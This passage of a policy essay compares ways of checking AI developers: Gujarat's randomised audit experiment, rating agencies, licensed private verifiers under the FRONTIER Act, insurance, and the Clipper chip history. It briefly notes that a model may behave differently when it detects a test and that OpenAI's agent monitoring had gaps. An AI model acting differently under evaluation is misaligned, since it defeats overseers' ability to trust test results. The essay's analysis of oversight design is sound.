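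Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Audit teams needed members with relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor who filed a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

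### The experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The test covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the ordinary rules.

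The treatment changed several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that their measurements could be checked, but not at which plants.

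In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, judged by how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the engineering colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the control plants, without warning the auditors. The results from the ordinary system were largely fictional. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements found that 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Inventing a narrow pass probably attracted less attention than inventing a perfect score.

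Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings at control plants falsely showed that the plant was within the limit. The treatment cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It did not end the cheating, since suspiciously many readings for airborne particles still fell just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

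About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution themselves. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group explain part of the result, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The researchers argue against this adjustment because those plants had a record of violations and other high readings.

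The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often remained over it. These plants had the most reason to cut because they risked the harshest penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity or other utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was under 10%. More truthful audits worked partly because Gujarat's regulator was already willing to punish serious offenders.

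Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out some of the plants' costs. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people taking the repeat measurements might have started to collude with the auditors.

### Which part of the treatment worked

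The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, payment from a central fund, higher fees and repeat measurements, because every treatment plant got all four. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part alone with any precision. The researchers also expected the parts to depend on one another. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers as before.

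Accuracy pay started a year later, which gives some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the new payments began. This suggests that the money made auditors more honest, but something else might have changed at the same time. Repeat measurements may also matter by themselves, because auditors at control plants became more accurate after one of their plants had received a surprise visit.

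A government that copied only the cheapest part of this package, such as a central fund, could not count on getting the same result.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had the same payment structure in a more technical field. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold bundles of mortgages and other debts to investors, who often relied on an agency's rating to judge the risk, and regulators used the ratings too. The bank selling the bundle usually chose the agency and paid for the rating, so a strict agency could lose the business to a competitor. Many bundles with the highest rating later suffered heavy losses.

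Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that payment affected the ratings. At one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged these bundles more accurately than the team handling new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Another comparison covered companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. The agencies' models were also poor at predicting a nationwide fall in house prices, so the conflict of interest was probably not the only cause of the inaccurate ratings.

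Credit ratings were unreliable even though the industry had only a few large agencies, whose valuable reputations gave them a reason to be careful. This may be because investors could take years to discover that a rating was wrong, whereas a polluter's neighbour with the right instrument can catch a wrong pollution report the same day.

### What carries over to AI

Governments would need little technical skill to copy the Gujarat payment system for AI. A regulator could charge developers a fee, choose the testers and pay them from a common fund. This option also matters for proposals to license private verifiers. The regulator would probably need to assign testers for several years at a time, because testers would have to learn how each company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex fields such as financial auditing. Testers might still go easy on a developer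 in the hope of a job there, which was less of a risk with auditors of textile factories.

Gujarat's repeat measurements are harder to copy for AI. A technician there could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant in the same way. A second inspector can also recount the chips in a data centre or rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, though a thorough test may be expensive. But for many other AI risks, researchers do not agree on what to measure. Two honest testers could then reach different conclusions about the same model, and a regulator could not tell an honest disagreement from a dishonest report. Paying testers for accuracy would reward them for predicting the second tester's result.

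Rare failures are hard to detect even when everyone agrees on the test. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. A tester who ran 10,000 independent trials would have about a 99% chance of seeing no failure. A second tester would probably see none either, so repeating the test would probably not reveal whether the first tester had run the trials or made up the result.

Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. An AI developer could likewise prepare a model for a known test. Surprise checks on the version customers use would help with this. A model may also behave differently when its instructions look like a test, and surprise checks would not necessarily prevent that.

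The MCAS case suggests a cheaper precaution. Developers often change a model after testing it, for example by connecting it to new tools or letting it work for longer without supervision. A regulator could require them to report any change that gives the model more power to act, and to send the full safety analysis instead of a summary. A small staff could handle these reports, but some would have to be good enough engineers to notice when a seemingly small update needed a new test.

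Better reports would also need to have consequences, as they did in Gujarat. The British and American testing bodies cannot impose any, so even an honest report from them might not delay the release of a dangerous model.

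## Licensed private verifiers for AI developers

Some American legislators want to license private organisations to inspect AI developers, and to attach legal consequences to what the inspectors find. These verifiers, which US bills call independent verification organizations (IVOs), would hire the engineers that government agencies struggle to recruit, and the government would supervise the verifiers. Connecticut passed a small version in 2026, another version failed in California, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to take part. These schemes typically let developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there.

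### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark first published their idea of a regulatory market in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. The government first decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI system may approve a fraudulent transaction, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. To get a licence, a private organisation must show that its methods achieve that outcome. Every company the law covers must hire a licensed organisation, but it can choose which one and switch later. The organisation writes the detailed rules, monitors the company and penalises violations. The government audits the organisations and can take away their licences.

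Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce better ways of checking companies. A private regulator of banks might build software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. If this caught the same amount of fraud at a lower price, the regulator would win customers. But a regulator that caught less fraud could also charge less, and banks would probably find it easier to deal with, so the government has to be able to tell whether a regulator is cheaper because its methods are better or because it catches less.

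The scheme is meant to solve two problems. Legislatures and agencies are slow to turn a broad legal duty into something an engineer can test, so nearly all of them have handed that work to standards bodies. These unelected bodies then decide how much risk or unfairness the public should accept. In a regulatory market, elected governments would keep the decisions about values and delegate only the technical work.

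That division is hard to maintain when the government states the outcome as a principle. If the legislature doesn't decide how many accidents count as "reasonably low", or which of two definitions of fairness a hiring program must meet, the private regulator will. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case. These markets seem most promising where the government can state the outcome as a number and count the failures.

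Private regulators could also hold licences from several countries, and governments could agree to recognise one another's licences. This would suit frontier AI, since the same few models are sold in much of the world.

### Ball's opt-in version

Dean Ball wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* while he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verifiers. In his version, a government commission licenses the verifiers, and each verifier publishes its own technical standards for safety and security. Developers can choose whether to join. Those that do must meet their verifier's standards and accept an annual audit. In return, nobody can sue them in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

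Ball defends this shield by comparing AI to the telephone. If someone uses the phone system to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a developer can train a model to refuse a fraudster's request, while a phone company can't do much about what its customers say. Under Ball's proposal, the shield would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or a model that escaped from its developer's computers and harmed strangers. Legislators could also restrict it to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in damage.

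In Shavell's model of liability, a developer minimises x + p(x)h, where x is its spending on care and p(x)h is the damages it expects to pay. The shield removes the second term for harm that users cause, so the developer has little financial reason to spend more on care than its verifier requires. A strict verifier might require more care than the threat of lawsuits did, especially where victims would never have found out whom to sue, but a lenient one would leave the public worse off than before.

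Ball expects developers to look for the most lenient verifier and proposes an unusual safeguard. If the commission finds that a verifier was negligent, it can revoke the verifier's licence, and every developer that verifier certified then loses its shield. Suppose companies A and B share a lenient verifier, and B's badly checked model causes a disaster. A could lose its shield too, so it has a reason to avoid that verifier from the start.

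Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument. If the verifier's clients included two or three of the largest AI companies, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits, including any that had behaved well. The commission might therefore hesitate to revoke it, and the companies would know that. Smaller penalties, such as a fine on the verifier, would be more credible threats.

The framework also includes suggested rules for verifiers' staff, since many qualified people would come from AI companies. A statute could require staff to sell their shares in those companies, keep recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, and cap the proportion of staff with an industry background. A strict cap would protect verifiers' independence but reduce their expertise.

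Ball thinks the scheme would test private governance against ordinary tort law, because it is voluntary and developers could choose whichever they thought better. But they would choose based on their own interests, so if all of them joined, it might mean that the verifiers were good, or that the liability shield was valuable and the audits were easy.

### What legislators have written

Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the state schemes that followed. The table compares two of these schemes with the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026.

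| Scheme | Who takes part | Legal effect | Who licenses the verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 (failed in 2026) | Developers that want the shield | Shields the developer from tort liability | State attorney general |
| Connecticut's pilot (enacted in 2026) | Companies that want a certificate | Helps the company in court, without a full shield | State consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five |
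| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The largest developers, which have no choice | Protects the verifier from most lawsuits | US Commerce Department |

Virginia has only told a state commission to study the approach. Connecticut's pilot will run for several years, so it should eventually produce some evidence about whether companies want these certificates and whether judges take them seriously. A consumer-protection department is an odd choice to judge the testers of frontier models, but it may do well enough with testers of simpler products.

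Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sponsored the federal bill, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by size. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety plan is adequate, which is harder than checking whether the developer followed the plan. Smaller companies that have spent at least $1 billion need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own plans.

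The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to negotiate the wording. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any faults, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Developers that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The link between a bad report and a penalty would be much stronger than it is for the British or American testing bodies.

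The July text lets the Commerce Department raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. The department could therefore keep the law from covering too many companies as costs rise, but it could not extend the law to a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball also had a fellowship, praised the July bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, and Fathom praised it for similar reasons. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* states that philanthropists fund the group and that it takes no money from corporations, but Fathom has spent two years promoting this model and is not a neutral judge of it. Fathom also describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate bodies, whereas in Ball's version the verifier writes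 the technical standards and then tests whether its own client meets them.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version still relies on private verifiers and a regulator in the Commerce Department. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on the verifiers' judgment. According to BillTrack50's summary, the July bill would have overridden some state laws on AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers.

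### What private evaluators have done so far

Private evaluators have already examined some frontier developers without a licence. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

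This is good evidence that a private group can get inside access to a leading developer, understand what it finds and say something the company may not like. Readers still have to take much of what METR says on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason, but a company could give it for hiding almost anything about its research.

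In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal AI agents. Two outside researchers had tested the system for three weeks with deep access. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

Both companies chose to let the evaluators in, but a less confident company could have refused. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would be legally required to give its licensed verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could still black out trade secrets and security details in the public version, but the government could read the original and decide whether the redactions went too far. Outsiders would still know no more about the strongest evidence, but at least one official without a stake in the company could have seen it.

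The White House is relying on voluntary commitments for now. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They have also promised to announce a timeline for technical safety controls by then, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. The agreement sets no deadline for completing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

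### Can a government judge the verifiers?

If a government lacks the skill to judge an AI developer, it may not be able to judge the developer's inspector either. Under the July text, a new official called the Under Secretary for AI Security could grant a licence only after finding "every element" of the applicant's plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. An official who can't tell whether a hacking test would reveal a model's real ability can't make that finding honestly, and bank regulators were in the same position under Basel II.

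Still, some of the work is easier. There might be only a handful of verifiers, and their methods should change less often than the models. Accountants can check where a verifier's money comes from. The bill also provides for panels of outside experts to advise on licences. An agency could hide a known flaw in a model and see which verifiers found it, which would take only a few good engineers.

The government could also order repeat checks, which were among the changes that together made Gujarat's auditors more honest. The July text lets the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. For this to work, someone other than the first verifier should do the extra assessment, and the developer should not choose who.

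The verifier's harder problem is deciding whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough. Under the July text, it has if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model will probably bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the verifier puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 10% the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, so lenient and strict verifiers could each defend almost any answer.

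Tracking results would not help the government judge verifiers on catastrophic risks for a long time, because every verifier has a perfect record until the first catastrophe happens. Results are more useful for frequent accidents such as car crashes. If one verifier's customers have 20 crashes per million trips and another's have 35 on similar trips, the government can compare the two verifiers. Under the July text, a verifier would lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be too risky, unless it had warned about the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule is fair, but the government would still have to detect the excessive risk before a disaster.

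A government that licenses verifiers therefore needs fewer experts of its own, but it still needs some. The FAA delegated most of its approvals on the 737 MAX, yet it still needed engineers who could recognize that MCAS needed closer review.

### Who would do the work

Few people outside the AI companies can test a frontier model well, and the July bill partly accounts for this. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client. If no good verifier applied, the duty would never take effect. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are. Verifiers could hire specialists in fields such as biology for parts of the job, which would ease the shortage a little.

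A small market also makes it harder for verifiers to be independent. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, each verifier would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. An auditor with 50 textile factories as clients risks much less by displeasing one of them. With so few customers, competition could mostly encourage verifiers to please developers, though it was meant to keep verification rigorous.

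The July text includes rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure to prevent this. These rules are weaker than what Gujarat tried, because the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. If the regulator assigned verifiers instead, there would be less of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, though verifiers could still compete for assignments by showing the regulator that they found more faults.

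### Insurance as an alternative

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a dangerous model loses its own money, while a verifier that approves the same model may lose some reputation or its licence. The difference is especially large under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which would let victims sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, not for carelessness. Without that protection, a single large claim could bankrupt a verifier, and few people would start one.

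The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains why insurers often act as private regulators. They want to lower risks to offer cheaper policies and win customers, and after they sell a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money. Car insurers pay for safety training and use devices that record how people drive. An insurer of AI developers could likewise demand tests, watch for changes and charge careless companies more. It could hire private verifiers to do the checking, and they would answer to a client that wanted to hear about faults.

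Insurers currently know too little to do this well. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers can't see which AI models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones or notice when a customer takes more risks because it has insurance. CSIS adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. These problems might be smaller for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and, if cover were compulsory, an insurer could refuse to sell it without access to the company's records.

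Insurance works least well for the disasters that worry people most. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer that covers only the first $10 billion expects to pay $10 million a year. A premium based on the insurer's own losses therefore reflects only 1% of the expected harm, so it gives the developer only a weak reason to reduce the risk.

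An insurer would also be slow to learn from experience that its premium was wrong. If the true chance of disaster is 1% a year and an insurer prices it at 0.1%, the insurer still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time its low prices would draw customers from more careful insurers. Having its own money at stake does not protect an insurer from this mistake, and the managers who made it might have retired by the time the claim arrived. Insurance would work much better for frequent, moderate losses, such as fraud or data breaches, because the claims arrive quickly enough to learn from.

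Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes them, investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a regular fee. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose their money. If they thought a $1 billion bond had a 1% chance of being wiped out each year, they would want at least $10 million a year for that risk, and more if they thought the developer was getting careless. Regulators could require such bonds for a licence. The fee would be a useful public indication of how risky investors think the developer is, but a $1 billion bond would cover only a thousandth of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster.

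Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover the largest losses and charge developers a fee that reflects their risk. The government can raise far more money than an insurer, and it could reward safer companies directly. But it would have to work out how risky each developer was, which is the skill it lacked in the first place. Trout concedes that neither a government nor a company could pay for an existential catastrophe, one that destroyed humanity or its future. Such a catastrophe has to be prevented, because no later payment could make up for it.

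### Which checks the government should do itself

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems from other industries to decide which parts of AI auditing the state should do. They found that the best division of work depends on how dangerous the industry is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to check a company's claims. So they want public bodies to take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that let testers look inside the model. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management and security, and run tests in which they only send the model questions and read its answers.

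This seems a better division than giving verifiers everything or nothing. Many industries already audit management and computer security, so trained auditors are available and a government can recognise a bad audit. The inner workings of a frontier model are valuable secrets, and private firms with several competing clients are not well suited to keeping them. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this division on testing, since it would put government evaluators inside the companies.

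Nine case studies can't show that public auditors made any industry safer, because industries differ in many ways besides who audits them. Public testers can also lose their independence, and an agency that answers to a president who wants American AI to win may be under more pressure than a private firm.

Staffing these audits would also be expensive. Stein and colleagues expect that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for them, as nuclear and medicines regulators do. The budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre would pay for about 50 staff at the top British rate.

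## The Clipper chip and the spread of open encryption

A government that can't find enough inspectors might try to build its rule into the product instead. The United States tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the police listen with a court order. Hardly anyone outside government bought it. Most web traffic now relies on encryption that companies, universities and volunteers developed in the open, with some help from the government.

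Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Engineers measure a key's length in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and the work of trying them all.

### A chip with a spare key

In 1992 AT&T finished testing a small device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government cipher from 1977 with a 56-bit key. Sessions (1993), then FBI director, told the White House that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed a stronger chip whose output the police could decrypt in real time. He proposed buying 9,000 AT&T devices with this chip for about $9 million. At $1,000 each, they cost about half as much as the secure phones the FBI already used.

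President Clinton announced the plan that April. The directive in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993) required the Attorney General to pay for the devices from a fund of forfeited assets. Nobody had to use the chip, and even federal agencies could choose another product. Officials hoped that government purchases would make Clipper the normal choice.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains how the Clipper chip worked. The factory gave each chip a permanent secret key and split a copy into two parts, one held by the Commerce Department and the other by the Treasury. The phones encrypted each call with a temporary key. The chip also sent a block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a court order for a wiretap could read the serial number,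 collect both parts of the permanent key, decrypt the temporary key and listen to the call. Officials called this arrangement key escrow.

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, which allowed about 17 million times as many keys as DES. The government kept the design secret but let a few outside experts with security clearances examine it, and they found no significant shortcut for breaking it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw that let users defeat police access. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out, however, that the flaw did not expose users' calls to anyone else.

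The NSA had the skill to design a strong cipher, and the government could afford to place the first orders but couldn't make people want the product.

### Why customers refused it

The government asked for public comments on Clipper, and only two of the 320 it received were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that supports strong encryption. Many people did not trust the government to hold the keys. Others objected that the chips were expensive and came from a single supplier, and that customers could not check a secret cipher for themselves.

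Foreign customers had even less reason to buy it. Clipper phones would have given a German bank good protection against everyone except the American government, which might have been who the bank wanted to keep out. (In 2025, Chinese officials raised a similar fear about back doors in Nvidia's chips.) Twenty-six large computer companies criticised the plan through their trade association in May 1993.

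By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices, including models without Clipper. The model with only the Clipper cipher went mainly to the US government. According to Blaze's photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

Clipper would also have worked only against criminals who used it. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to. Officials replied that most criminals would use whatever everyone else used, but that required ordinary customers to buy Clipper first.

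From 1996 the government promoted a version without the chip, called "key recovery", in which approved private companies would hold the spare keys. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute to find out why this failed too. Most of them thought the main reason was the technology industry's warnings about losing foreign customers. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. After that, American companies had little hope of selling such products abroad.

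This evidence is limited because the interviewees were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and only about a fifth of the people approached agreed to take part. One former NSA official disagreed with the rest and credited court rulings and public anger about privacy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer when Clipper began, thought nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim. He suggested that the keys for phones sold in Turkey could have been held there, under Turkish court orders, but said that people did not rely on the NSA for market studies.

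Kehl and colleagues give more weight to Blaze's discovery of a flaw, which they call the "final death blow" for the chip. Jarvis and Martin reply that key escrow remained government policy until about 1997, and that no interviewee named the flaw as the main reason it ended. The flaw may well have ended the chip but not the wider policy.

Free software played little part in Clipper's defeat. Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, in 1991, and it spread around the world. But most people found it very hard to use, and a White House official told Jarvis and Martin that PGP was "background noise" in the policy debate. Customers rejected Clipper years before open encryption tools were easy enough to use in its place.

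### How the export limits loosened

Americans could legally use any encryption they liked in the United States, but the government restricted exports. Until 1996 it treated encryption as a munition, and the State Department generally refused export licences for products with keys longer than 40 bits, with exceptions for banks and some other users. Many companies didn't want to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one everywhere, and the export limit weakened encryption in the United States too.

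A 40-bit key gave little protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) notes that someone broke one in 3.5 hours in January 1997. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same equipment would have needed about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed that equipment costing less than $250,000 could break a 56-bit key within days.

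The government first used the export rules to promote key escrow. The White House (1994) offered to let companies export products containing the Clipper chip to most countries. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they were developing key recovery. Export licences lasted six months, so the government could refuse to renew them if a company made no progress. More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to develop the technology. It is unclear how many intended to finish developing it, and in 1997 one of the alliance's founders attacked key recovery in The New York Times.

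In late 1996 the president also moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. In September 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and a year later it announced that it would remove almost all the remaining limits. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, put this into effect in January 2000 with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies could export products with keys of any length to private customers after a technical review, and could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Exports to countries under sanctions remained restricted. In October the bureau further eased sales to the European Union and eight other countries.

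The January rule was even more lenient toward free software. Programmers could publish most open encryption code online without a review, as long as they told the agency where to find it. Under the old rules, the State Department had let an engineer named Phil Karn export a book of encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs. In a separate case, a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the Constitution.

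By then the controls had clearly failed to keep strong encryption inside the United States. A June 1999 study by George Washington University, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found more than 800 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. Software can be copied and sent abroad at almost no cost, so encryption exports were much harder to control than the AI chip exports that BIS regulates.

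The export limits also left a lasting weakness. In 2015, some browsers and websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and researchers showed that an attacker could make them use those keys and then break the encryption within hours.

### The officials' case

Officials had a reasonable case for Clipper. US police had long been allowed to tap phones with a court order, and the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) said the chip gave them "no new authorities". Without something like it, police might be unable to understand encrypted calls even when a judge had approved the wiretap. The other obvious way to preserve wiretaps was to keep everyone's encryption weak, which would also have helped thieves and foreign spies. Clipper was meant to give the public strong protection and the police access, but it depended on people trusting the agencies that held the keys.

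In the 1990s, the threat from encryption was mostly a prediction. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, later told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. Since then, strong encryption has hindered some investigations. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and dropped the case only after another company found a way in. Baker now says "we were right" about the criminal and terrorist misuse that the NSA predicted.

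It is harder to say how often this happens. The FBI reported that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. Press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a large number, though investigators could have found other evidence in some cases.

Critics of key escrow had warned that spies and criminals would try to steal the keys. In 2024, the US government found that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Federal officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging apps. The case shows that a system built for lawful access can be very useful to a foreign government, although the hackers did not attack a key-escrow system.

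### How open tools encrypted the web

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers agree on a temporary key that nobody else holds. They use a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS), which grew out of a system that the browser company Netscape released in 1995. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer standards body, took it over and publishes the specification for free, so anyone can write software that follows it or check it for mistakes.

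Many websites use a free program called OpenSSL to run the protocol. It began in 1998 and built on code that two programmers had written in Australia, outside the reach of US export controls.

The browser also needs to know that it has reached the real bank. A website proves this with a certificate, a digital document signed by an organisation that browsers trust. Certificates usually cost money, and somebody had to install and renew them by hand, so many small websites did without encryption.

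Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free certificates in 2015 and automated the whole process. The website's software requests a certificate, receives a random code, and places the code at a particular address on the site. Let's Encrypt issues the certificate if it finds the code there, since this shows that the requester controls the site. The software can renew the certificate in the same way before it expires. A fraudster who controls a site can also get a certificate, because the check does not test whether the requester is honest.

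In 2014 about 30% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. The figure is now about 80% worldwide, and higher in the United States. Let's Encrypt was one of several causes. The 2013 leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, made people more worried about surveillance. Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and its browser later labelled unencrypted sites "not secure". A few large companies therefore put a good deal of pressure on websites to use encryption, although no law required it for the web as a whole.

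The government still played an important part in the spread of open encryption. In 1997 NIST, which had helped to run Clipper, invited cryptographers around the world to design a replacement for DES. Fifteen designs qualified. NIST published them all, and the competing teams spent the next two years trying to break one another's ciphers. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and now protects much of the world's web traffic. The NSA later approved it for top-secret information.

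NIST held no copies of AES users' keys, and customers abroad could have their own experts study the cipher instead of taking NIST's word that it was strong. NIST also gave everyone a single cipher to build into their products, which a crowd of volunteers might have struggled to settle on.

But a public standard can also contain a deliberate weakness. NIST later approved a random-number generator that the NSA had written. Outside researchers noticed a dangerous weakness in 2007, and in 2013 The New York Times reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had planted it. By then several companies had included the generator in their products. Outsiders were able to find the problem because the design was published, but NIST did not withdraw the generator until 2014.

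### Why websites adopted encryption voluntarily

A shop that encrypts its website benefits immediately because it protects its customers' card numbers. Clipper's extra benefit was mostly for the police, while the customer had to accept the extra risk. Let's Encrypt also cut the cost of encrypting a website to almost nothing, which mattered for sites with little to gain.

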